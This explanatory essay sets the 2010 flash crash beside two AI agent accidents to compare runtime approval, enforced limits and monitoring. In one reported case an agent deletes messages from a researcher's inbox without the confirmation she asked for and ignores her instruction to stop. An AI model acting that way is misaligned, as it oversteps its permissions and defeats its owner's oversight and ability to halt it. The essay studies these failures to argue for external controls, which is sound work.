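On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff from the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings.

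A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It would aim to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 3,600 if volume rose to 40,000.

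High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this feedback loop as the core of the official explanation. In 13 minutes the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, according to *The Flash Crash*, an academic paper that quotes the official findings.

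At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, without needing a person's approval. When trading resumed, the price rose by nearly 4% in three minutes. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with the recovery and said it had allowed people to enter, change or cancel orders.

CME Group stood to benefit from that explanation, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause. But the timing supports it. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, though long enough for trading software to react and for people already watching to cancel or place orders.

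The pause applied to only one market. *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020) points out that the New York Stock Exchange did not apply its own pause, so traders could continue there. A second crisis, in individual shares, began at about the same time. The pause also did not change the original seller's instructions. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising.

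The seller's algorithm followed its pre-authorised limits, which covered the number of contracts and the share of trading volume, but not the price. The E-mini fell by about 5% between 2:41 and 2:44. A rule to stop selling after a 3% fall from the 2:41 price would have halted the algorithm before the exchange stepped in, although it could have left the seller with many contracts still to sell. An AI agent told to "sell gradually" would need a minimum price for the same reason.

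### Two accidents with AI agents

There is much less public evidence on accidents with AI agents. In one case, an OpenAI employee built a crypto-trading agent called Lobstar Wilde and gave it $50,000. On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, the agent tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it held. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the loss at about $250,000, based on the agent's own account.

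The agent's builder had told it to "make no mistakes", but software can't enforce that instruction because it doesn't define a mistake. Software can enforce a limit of $100 per transfer, which would have allowed the tip and blocked the rest. Finder mentions neither a transfer limit nor an approval step, and nothing stopped the payment. In effect, the transfer was only logged, and logging couldn't recover the money.

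A brokerage account might not have protected the owner either. The US scheme that compensates customers when a broker fails doesn't cover trades they didn't intend. Finder notes that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. The comparison may show who or what made the mistake, but under Robinhood's terms the customer still bears the loss.

Yan describes the other case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and didn't stop when she told it to.

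She had asked for runtime approval, but nothing outside the agent enforced that request or her instruction to stop. She was watching the agent and noticed the problem, as an owner who switches from approving actions to monitoring them expects to do, but she couldn't stop it by sending a message. A trading agent could likewise keep trading after its owner sends "stop trading", so the owner would do better to disconnect it at the broker.

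The email service could have enforced her instruction by letting the agent read and label messages but not delete them. The agent could then have marked messages for deletion and left her to delete them. Read-only access to a share account works in much the same way.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Runtime approval | Pre-authorised limits | Logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | Enforced, but the trader approved everything | Enforced for single shares, but the basket had only a soft limit | Staff missed the alerts, and the trader noticed while checking something else |
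| Knight Capital, 2012 | None for individual trades | A $2 million limit existed, but nothing enforced it | Staff didn't act on the emails, and their attempted repair made things worse |
| Flash crash, 2010 | None for individual trades | The seller's algorithm had no price limit, but the exchange enforced a pause | The algorithm kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause |
| Crypto transfer, 2026 | None reported | None reported | The record came too late to recover the money |
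| Email deletion | Requested, but not enforced | None reported | The owner noticed, but the agent ignored her |

Enforced limits performed best in this table, mainly because they stopped most of a very large mistaken order at Citigroup. Approval performed badly, but it was properly in force in only one of the five cases, and there the trader was approving their own order. The table therefore provides little evidence of how well an independent person would check an agent's trades.

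### Mistakes that never become accidents

Accident reports also leave out the mistakes that controls stop. Suppose a firm's staff and software produce 2,000 mistaken orders a year and its limits block 1,998 of them. If one of the other two causes a large loss, regulators may publish a report on how the limits failed, but the blocked orders appear only in the firm's own records. Accident reports also omit the bad trades that human approval prevents, since an owner who refuses one has no accident to report.

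The reports can't give an error rate for the same reason. The disastrous failure of Knight's router on one morning doesn't show how often such routers fail. The two agent cases don't show whether agents make more mistakes than people, because nobody has counted how many transfers and deletions agents carried out correctly.

Regulators mostly investigate large losses at large firms. An agent that wastes $200 of a $1,000 account is unlikely to attract an investigation, even if the same thing happens to thousands of customers. Together, these small, repeated losses could exceed the loss from a single large accident, and they might need different controls, such as a limit on the number of trades.

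Conclusions about what would have prevented an accident also vary in strength. The FCA's conclusion about the missing basket limit is well supported, because a $444 billion basket would have exceeded a $4 billion limit. The SEC's suggestion of a second technician is less certain, since that person might have missed the eighth server too. Neither regulator estimated how much the extra control would delay work or how many good orders it would block by mistake.

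Firms could fill some of these gaps with records they already have. Citigroup's case is unusually informative because the FCA published the value of the orders each control stopped. Regulators could collect the same breakdown for mistaken orders that never reached the market, and publish the totals without naming the firms.
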